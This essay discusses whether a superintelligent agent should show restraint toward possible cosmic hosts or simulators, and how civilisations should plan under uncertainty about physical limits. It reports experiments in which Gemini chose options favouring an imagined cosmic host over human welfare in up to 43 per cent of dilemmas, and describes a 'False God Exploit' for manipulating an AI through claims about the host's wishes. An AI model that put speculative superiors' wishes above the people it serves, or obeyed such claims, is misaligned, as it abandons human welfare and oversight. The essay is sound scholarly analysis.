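The simulation route matters most for an agent's safety, because simulators could intervene at any time. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, reports that he once put the chance that we live in a simulation at 20 to 30 per cent, but that by 2025 he avoided giving a figure.

Lincoln Cannon, who defends a religious form of transhumanism in *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), goes further than Bostrom. He calls it incoherent to trust that humanity will become superhuman while doubting that superhuman minds already exist. But some civilisation has to be first in any region, and if life is rare enough, the first could become superhuman without ever having a superior within reach.

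The members of a cosmic host might share norms, much as countries share the laws of war. Bostrom thinks we would have a prudential reason to respect these norms, since the host might treat us according to how we behave. He also gives moral reasons that would apply even if the host never did anything to us. The host's norms might be part of morality. Or they might deserve respect in the way that a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else asks. The host might also know more about morality than we do, as it presumably does about nearly everything else.

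Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a good cosmic citizen that cooperates, respects the host's preferences and does not insist on getting its own way. The host may even want us to build one, because a superintelligence would be better than we are at working out cosmic norms and acting on them. He therefore suspects that the host would dislike delays that make it more likely that nobody ever builds one. If the leading developer stops for six months to check its safety measures, the pause cannot last because competitors will soon catch up, but a worldwide six-month ban could become permanent. Bostrom says it is very unclear whether a later superintelligence would be more or less acceptable to the host.

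*What can we say about the cosmic host* breaks his case into five assumptions. The host's members must be rational, able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the universe at large. Those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent.

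The essay also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because many parties expect one another to follow it. If a rule holds only because someone stronger can enforce it with almost no effort, those under it may be wise to obey, but it's less clear why they would have a moral duty to. Distance makes true norms hard to establish, since sending a question across the galaxy and getting an answer could take 200,000 years.

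The essay mainly objects that humility has little practical use for someone who doesn't know what the norms are. It proposes a minimal set of norms that rational, cooperative civilisations might share: keep beliefs accurate, give weight to every being with moral status, prioritise preventing extreme suffering, cooperate with others who reason similarly, and avoid irreversible harm. These principles may be good, but they closely resemble what some human ethicists already recommend, which is a reason to suspect that people are attributing their own values to the host.

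### When does restraint pay?

The prudential part of these arguments can be written as an inequality, with losses measured as shares of what the agent stands to have. Restraint means giving up a share *c*. A superior mind that could affect the agent exists with probability *p* and can impose a loss *L*. If it exists, it wants restraint with probability *q*, wants the opposite with probability *r*, and otherwise does not care.

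An agent that shows restraint pays *c* for certain, and also loses *L* if the superior wanted the opposite, so its expected loss is *c* + *prL*. An agent that does not show restraint has an expected loss of *pqL*. Restraint is better if

*p*(*q* − *r*)*L* > *c*

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *L* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.001. Then *q* − *r* must be greater than 0.001 ÷ 0.05, which is 0.02. The agent has to think the superior is only slightly more likely to want restraint than the opposite, for example 32 per cent against 29.

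The loss can be a punishment or, as in Matolcsi's proposal, a missed reward. The probability *p* is smaller than the probability that a cosmic host exists, because nearly all civilisations in an infinite universe would be too far away to ever reach the agent.

The loss can be far below 0.001. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the idea that superintelligences would spare humans, calculates an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would lose only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

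Sparing the Earth may lose more through delay than through forgone sunlight, because the quickest way to expand might be to turn the whole planet into a factory. Matolcsi cites Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of range. If other civilisations are expanding towards us, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than about one part in a hundred million per year.

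| Cost of restraint, *c* | Probability of a superior, *p* | Loss, *L* | *q* − *r* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 2, which is impossible |
| 10⁻⁸ (a year's delay) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (the Earth's sunlight) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |

Yudkowsky himself argues that a sacrifice is not worth making just because it is small. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and he does not send that to everyone who asks. In the inequality, if *q* equals *r*, the left side is zero and restraint is not worth even a tiny sacrifice. If *r* is larger, by the same reasoning the agent should do the opposite of restraint. When restraint requires very little sacrifice, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether *q* or *r* is larger.

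### What would a superior want?

Nobody knows what a superior would want, and different superiors could want incompatible things. Sandberg's sleeping civilisations would care whether a newcomer took their stars, but probably not whether it spared the species that built it. An elder afraid of rivals might prefer a newcomer that never expanded. Bostrom's host might want an ambitious project to go ahead. If we live in a simulation, we could have a reason to be bold. In *Living in the shadow of superintelligence*, an early LessWrong discussion, one reader recalls the inventor Ray Kurzweil's suggestion that our best hope of avoiding being switched off would be not to be boring.

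So an agent has to estimate *q* and *r* separately for each kind of restraint. When *c* is 0.001, the agent in the example needs to detect a difference of two percentage points between two probabilities it can barely estimate, and it could easily get the sign of that difference wrong.

Supporters of restraint might reply that every superior was once young and vulnerable, and so would have had reason to favour rules that protect the weak. This is some evidence that *q* is larger than *r*. But the superiors that exist now might be the ones that got ahead by destroying their rivals early, in which case they would have learned the opposite lesson.

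A better reply is that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. An agent that spares a planet can still destroy it later, but an agent that destroys a planet full of people cannot bring them back. A superior that wanted the planet gone might therefore lose little by the delay and punish it lightly. Suppose *q* and *r* are both 0.2, but the loss is 0.5 for wrongly destroying the planet and only 0.1 for wrongly sparing it. The expected benefit of restraint is then

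0.1 × (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.008

or eight times its cost, even though the two demands are equally likely. This makes a fairly good case for sparing inhabited planets. It does much less for a general policy of not expanding, because galaxies that have moved out of reach are lost for good.

Deferring to a superior mind also exposes an agent to manipulation by other people. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, published in 2026 by the same author as the reply to Bostrom, reports experiments in which AI models discussed the cosmic host at length. One of Google's Gemini models identified a "False God Exploit". If an AI will do whatever the host wants, an attacker can control it by convincing it that the host wants something in particular.

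### Can a tiny chance be enough?

The inequality requires more than a nonzero chance that a benevolent superior exists, which is all the weak form of the Alpha Omega argument assumes. If *L* is a share of what the agent stands to have, it cannot exceed 1. A one in a trillion chance of losing everything therefore cannot justify giving up a thousandth of it, though it might justify giving up less than a trillionth.

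The problem returns if a superior could offer or take away far more than the agent could ever own, such as a place in a much larger universe outside the simulation. *L* then has no upper limit, and someone could justify any demand by imagining a large enough reward. Tiny probabilities of vast resources cause the same problem in long-term planning.

The usual objection to such arguments is that for every imagined superior that rewards an act, there is another that punishes it. *The Alpha Omega Theorem* replies that these possibilities are not equally likely, and suggests weighting each religion by its share of believers. A commenter answers that these shares have changed drastically over history. They also depend on conquest, trade and birth rates, which have nothing to do with the wishes of an alien superintelligence. An agent that can find no better evidence has good reason to ignore extreme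 possibilities when the case for reward is no stronger than the case for punishment.

### Looking before deciding

An agent could try to find out whether it has a superior. With *c* at 0.001 and *L* at 0.5, restraint is worthwhile only if *p* is at least 0.002, so a search that pushed *p* below this would remove the case for restraint. One participant in *Living in the shadow of superintelligence* thinks the lack of any sign of a superior is already reason enough for humans to carry on as before, and that they should think again if they ever see one.

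A search might rule out a rival that leaves visible traces, such as waste heat from nearby stars, but it would do little to rule out simulators, who control everything the agent sees. Matolcsi thinks a young AI could hardly ever be confident that it was in the real world, because the simulators could tamper with its senses and even its reasoning. But he expects its doubts to fade as it spreads, because it would seem less and less plausible that anyone would bother to simulate so much.

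His proposal therefore rewards an AI only if it changes its own code so that it can never harm humans, and does so before investigating whether it is in a simulation. An AI that starts investigating first gets nothing more than the server. Without this rule, an AI would do better to investigate first and show restraint only if it found a superior.

An agent has reason to bind itself in advance only if it expects greater minds to reward commitments made in ignorance, so it must still guess what they want. It must also be able to change itself reliably. Matolcsi accepts that this may be hard, because the AI would have to solve the same control problem for its successors that its makers failed to solve for it.

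Bostrom also notes that some prudential reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on uncertainty and disappear once a civilisation knows more about its position. If so, a host that cares about the outcome might want us to make certain choices now, while our ignorance still gives us a selfish reason to be fair. The moral reasons he gives, however, would still apply to an agent that knew nobody could punish it.

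### Influence without contact

Alexander's pact, and part of Bostrom's case, involve superiors that could never affect the agent. Whether such superiors should influence its decisions depends on a dispute in decision theory. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, including what it would indicate about other agents who think alike. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that would have looked best before the agent knew its situation, which means paying the $5 in the coin puzzle.

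Causal and evidential reasoners can choose differently when two agents in separate universes each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. A causal reasoner never cooperates, because its choice cannot change the other's, and refusing gets it 2 more if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other refuses. An evidential reasoner also considers the probability *m* that the other agent will make the same choice. It expects 3*m* from cooperating and *m* + 5(1 − *m*) from refusing, so it cooperates if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

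Evidential cooperation in large worlds extends this to everyone in a very large universe who might reason alike. As noted in the reply to Bostrom, the argument fails if civilisations think in unrelated ways. Minds that evolved separately might not use the same decision theory, in which case one agent's choice would be poor evidence of another's.

The 2026 experiments give a small indication of how much the choice of decision theory can matter in practice. AI models were given 30 moral dilemmas, each with one option that favoured human welfare, one that reduced suffering and one that matched the host's likely wishes. Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's option 18 per cent of the time without special instructions, and 35 per cent after reading a set of principles based on the view that the host very likely exists. These principles came from a simulated debate between six ethical outlooks, according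 to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*.

A different document, which left out aliens and simulations but instructed the model to choose as if setting a policy for all similar agents, raised Gemini's figure to 43 per cent. The decision theory therefore seems to have affected Gemini more than the discussion of the host did, although this document also omitted a rule that put preventing suffering first, which may explain part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only three percentage points after reading the host principles. Most of the tests involved only three runs, and the models may have been responding to the documents' style without following the reasoning.

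The case for restraint does not depend entirely on this dispute. A simulator can watch what the agent does and respond, and an older civilisation may arrive later and find out what it did. Causal decision theory counts these effects too. Suppose that of the 0.1 probability of a superior in the example, only 0.02 comes from superiors that could observe the agent and respond. A causal reasoner would then need *q* − *r* to be above 0.1 instead of 0.02. An agent that could not decide between the theories might count the remaining 0.08 at half its value, which would put the threshold at about 0.033.

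## What does the uncertainty change in planning for the long term?

Doubt about the limits also makes it harder to say how much the future could be worth. Anyone who estimates how many lives it could contain has to assume how much computing, or how many people, a given amount of matter can support. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made such an estimate for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that technology already outlined on paper could get 10⁴² operations per second from each, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then run

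10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at once. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. Bostrom compares this with two other estimates.

| What the estimate assumes | Lives forgone per century of delay |
|---|---|
| Technology could make use of all the order that the supercluster is losing | 10⁴⁶ |
| Computers could run minds, using designs already outlined | 10³⁸ |
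| Ten billion biological people could live around each star | 10²³ |

All three estimates concern the same supercluster, and they differ by up to a factor of 10²³ because they assume different technology. Even the middle estimate is well short of the physical limits. A star like the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so at 10⁴² operations per second, each operation would use about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. That is about 140,000 times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature.

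Bostrom's main conclusion doesn't depend on these numbers, because the number of lives per star changes the value of safety and the value of speed in the same proportion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can speed up or delay settlement by decades at most. He therefore argues that reducing the risk of extinction, or of a similarly permanent disaster, by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, makes the case for safety look even stronger, because by his figures the expansion of space would take 50 million years to carry 1 per cent of the reachable universe out of range.

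The conclusion still depends on cosmology. Ord's figure assumes that dark energy keeps a constant density, and if the expansion of space does not keep accelerating, a delay might put nothing permanently out of reach. The conclusion also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom points out that someone who cares mainly about people already alive should put more weight on speed, since those people could die of old age before the benefits arrive.

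### Unlikely limits with enormous stakes

The limits matter much more when a civilisation has to choose between using the physics it knows and looking for something better. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent confident that its present limits are correct and allow a future worth 1 unit, and thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the true limits allow one worth a million. The expected value is 0.999 + 1,000, or about 1,001. A plan that makes the likely future 50 per cent better adds about 0.5 to this, while a plan that improves only the unlikely future, by 1 per cent, adds 10.

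The expected value may not be finite. If each further tenfold increase in the limit is half as likely as the one before, it contributes five times as much to the expected value, and the sum grows without bound. If each is a twentieth as likely, the contributions halve each time and the sum stays finite. It is hard to see how a civilisation could find evidence for which pattern is right, because the answer depends entirely on undiscovered physics.

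*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either on mosquito nets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but if the universe has the right structure, it might allow happy minds to exist for ever. Even if the chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value because infinitely many lives are at stake.

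Wilkinson defends choosing the research, arguing that our intuitions about small probabilities are too unreliable to count for much against it. He cites a finding that jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. Ord gives a physical reason to doubt that the research could succeed. Some schemes for endless computing need structures that grow without limit, and in an accelerating universe nothing more than about 17 billion light years away could ever return. This lowers the probability of success but not to zero, and Wilkinson's argument only requires a probability above zero.

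Wei Dai's 2018 essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* considers an even larger potential gain. Our universe may be a simulation inside one with far more computing power, and our descendants might find a way to leave the simulation or to influence what happens outside it. Dai recommends first improving humanity's ability to reason about philosophical questions, so that a more capable civilisation can later work out whether to try. This seems sensible, though that civilisation will still need some way of dealing with tiny probabilities.

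### Timid, reckless or inconsistent

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of dealing with tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs has a serious drawback. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

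A civilisation could face the same series of choices in its own research. Suppose each new experiment would multiply its resources by ten but carry a 0.1 per cent risk of destroying it. Each experiment looks worthwhile on its own, but after 693 of them the civilisation has only an even chance of still existing.

One way out is to be timid, which means holding that past some point no gain, however large, justifies a slightly greater risk. This follows if value has an upper limit. But Beckstead and Thomas show that timid theories make choices depend on things that nobody can affect. If distant galaxies already contain a great deal of value, the total may be close to its limit, and helping hundreds of millions of people here would then hardly matter. A timid civilisation would have to know what had happened beyond its horizon before it could decide whether to look for better physics.

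Another timid approach is to ignore very small probabilities. This requires a threshold, and it gives strange results for probabilities near that threshold. A project whose chance of creating one life is just above the threshold would rank above a project whose chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is just below it.

The reckless alternative is to accept that a large enough prize can justify giving up any certain good for any chance of winning it, however small. Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone who accepts this must give up at least one very plausible principle. One such principle is that a gamble cannot be better than another if it never turns out better. A closely related one is that a gamble must be worse than an option that is better than every possible result of the gamble. A reckless agent will also usually prefer any chance of an infinite prize to any finite good.

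In one thought experiment, our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that nothing infinite is possible. They can build a wonderful but finite society, or spend their resources looking for an infinite prize. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, growing more confident that it is hopeless but carrying on because they are never completely certain. They are the civilisation in the four-conditions argument, which cannot be certain that it has reached the top, and their doubt leads them to give up almost everything they could have had.

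The remaining option is to deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. A civilisation that reasoned like this could approve each of a series of changes and still reject the overall result. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour this option, but they think their paradox makes it somewhat more credible.

Being unsure which moral theory is right does not easily protect people from recklessness either. If they weigh theories by their probability, as expected utility theory weighs outcomes, a slight belief in a reckless theory is enough to make their decisions reckless, because its stakes have no upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this may be a reason not to weigh moral theories this way. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, whose argument the EA Forum post *Summary* describes, suggests a middle position in which some of these options have no definite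 ranking. That would permit a civilisation to stop searching without requiring it to.

### When to stop searching

Even among civilisations that agree about the physics, some should search and others should not. Suppose a search costs 1 per cent of a civilisation's resources and has a 0.1 per cent chance of multiplying what remains by 1,000. If value is proportional to resources, the search changes the expected value by a factor of

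0.99 × (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000) = 0.99 × 1.999 ≈ 1.98

which nearly doubles it. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, each doubling adds the same amount, however much the civilisation already has. The expected change is then

ln 0.99 + 0.001 × ln 1,000 ≈ −0.0101 + 0.0069

This is about −0.003, so the civilisation should not search. The table also includes a case in which value levels off. In that case, value is *R*/(1 + *R*), where *R* is the civilisation's resources as a multiple of what it has now. Value is therefore 0.5 at present and can never exceed 1.

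| How value grows with resources | Should it search? | Lowest chance of success that would justify the search |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | Yes | 0.001% |
| With the logarithm | No | 0.15% |
| Levelling off | No | 0.5% |

Extra wealth adds little to the well-being of someone who is already rich. Bostrom suggests that future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, which might not add less and less as a person gains more of them.

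Because the logarithm has no upper limit, it makes a civilisation more cautious but not timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. With the same 0.1 per cent chance, a prize of about 23,000 times the civilisation's resources would justify the search. If the chance were one in a million, the prize would have to be about 10⁴³⁶⁵ times its resources. If value levels off instead, no prize would justify a search with a 0.1 per cent chance of success.

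Each failed search should also make the civilisation less confident that an improvement exists and that the next search will succeed. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a thousandfold improvement exists, and each search would have a one in five chance of finding it if it did. If value grows with the logarithm, the civilisation should stop after 13 failures, having spent 12 per cent of its resources; if value is proportional, it should stop after 35, having spent 30 per cent. In both cases, the improvement could still exist when it stops.

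The one-in-five chance is the hardest number to justify, because nobody knows how likely a search is to find something nobody has thought of. If it were one in a hundred, 35 failures would reduce the 10 per cent belief only to about 7 per cent. But stopping need not be permanent, since a civilisation could end its expensive searches, keep a few people on the problem, and start again if they found something promising.

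### Keeping options open

A mistaken belief that the limit has been reached does most harm when it leads to an irreversible action. A civilisation that thinks it has found the best possible computer might convert every star system it reaches into copies of that computer, with no means of altering them. If it later finds a better design, it can never use that design in those systems. If it had kept the means to rebuild, it would have lost only the time before the discovery and the resources used in rebuilding.

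Ord's figures make it possible to compare this loss with the loss from waiting.

Setting out a million years late would put about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of range. The share lost grows roughly in proportion to the delay up to a billion years, when it is about a fifth. After ten billion years it is about four-fifths.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a million years of further research would reveal a design twice as good. If value is proportional to computing, waiting raises the expected value by 1 per cent and loses 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, so the civilisation should wait. Waiting would remain worthwhile as long as the research took less than about 50 million years.

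These small percentages amount to enormous losses, about three galaxies for each year of delay. Waiting may also be dangerous. A year's delay loses only about a five-billionth of the reachable galaxies, so a one-in-a-billion chance per year of being destroyed while waiting would matter five times as much.

The civilisation could avoid much of this conflict by sending out settlers at once and letting them rebuild their machines when better ideas arrive. Ord estimates that neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages before the expansion of the universe cuts them off from one another, in about 150 billion years. After that, a region with an inferior design would have to discover the better one for itself.

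Flexibility also has a drawback, because settlers who can change their machines can also change their goals. Ord warns that a civilisation's values might drift so far over billions of years that its original aims fail. A civilisation could prevent this by fixing its values permanently, but then it could not correct a moral mistake. Some such choices may come soon. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources could become locked in during this century and shape civilisation indefinitely.

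### Experiments that could end the search

Looking for new physics can be dangerous as well as expensive. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord considers what would happen if all progress moved forward by one year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because the Sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final, probably much higher, quality. But if some discovery causes the end, the end comes a year sooner and people lose a year. Whether faster progress is good therefore depends on what eventually ends humanity.

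Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years with more energy than any collider has reached, without destroying it, which offers some reassurance about particle collisions. An experiment designed to create conditions that occur nowhere in nature would have no such evidence of safety.

The thousandfold search shows how badly simple rules can handle this danger. If value is proportional to resources, the search is worth running even with a 49 per cent chance that it destroys the civilisation. If value instead grows with the logarithm of resources, no prize could justify any risk of losing everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Neither answer seems acceptable, and a civilisation would need a better account of how bad its own destruction would be before it could choose its experiments.

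A civilisation could also choose when to run dangerous experiments. A disaster that spread from here at the speed of light, starting today, could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. Once the groups of galaxies have lost contact, a disaster in one could not reach the others. On Ord's timetable, this is a reason to postpone the most dangerous experiments for 150 billion years. The drawback is that a successful group could not tell the others what it had found.

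### Better technology or better values?

Vinding starts from the idea that technology will eventually reach an optimum, probably much the same one whoever develops it. The best tools can serve almost any values, so the values and institutions of the people who control them are much less predictable. He therefore suggests that people who care about the long term should work on values and institutions instead of trying to speed up technology. He adds that computing power has clearly risen over recent decades, while values and institutions have not clearly moved in any direction.

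Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* measures the value of the future as the area under a curve of value over time. Suppose civilisation spends a billion years at its technological peak. Reaching the peak a year earlier adds at most one more year there, or a billionth of the total. Making those billion years 0.1 per cent better through wiser values adds as much as a million extra years. But a change in values adds this much only if it lasts, and the effects of most attempts to influence the distant future may fade.

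Being wrong about where the optimum lies does not by itself weaken Vinding's case. If the true limit is a thousand times higher than physicists think and everyone eventually reaches it, faster research still changes only the date. The case is weaker if civilisations can stop at different levels. One that mistakes a plateau for the optimum may never resume its search, so a discovery made before it stops could have a permanent effect. Speed could also matter between rivals, because the first to find some hidden physics might be able to stop the others from ever catching up.

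Suppose a civilisation has a 5 per cent chance of settling permanently for a tenth of what it could have achieved. Its expected loss is 4.5 per cent, which by Ord's figures is as much as it would lose by waiting more than 200 million years. Reaching the plateau sooner would not reduce this loss. The civilisation would do better to fund some unfashionable research, record which ideas it has tested, and leave its descendants free to rebuild what it has built. These measures mostly concern institutions, so on this point doubt about the optimum supports Vinding's advice.
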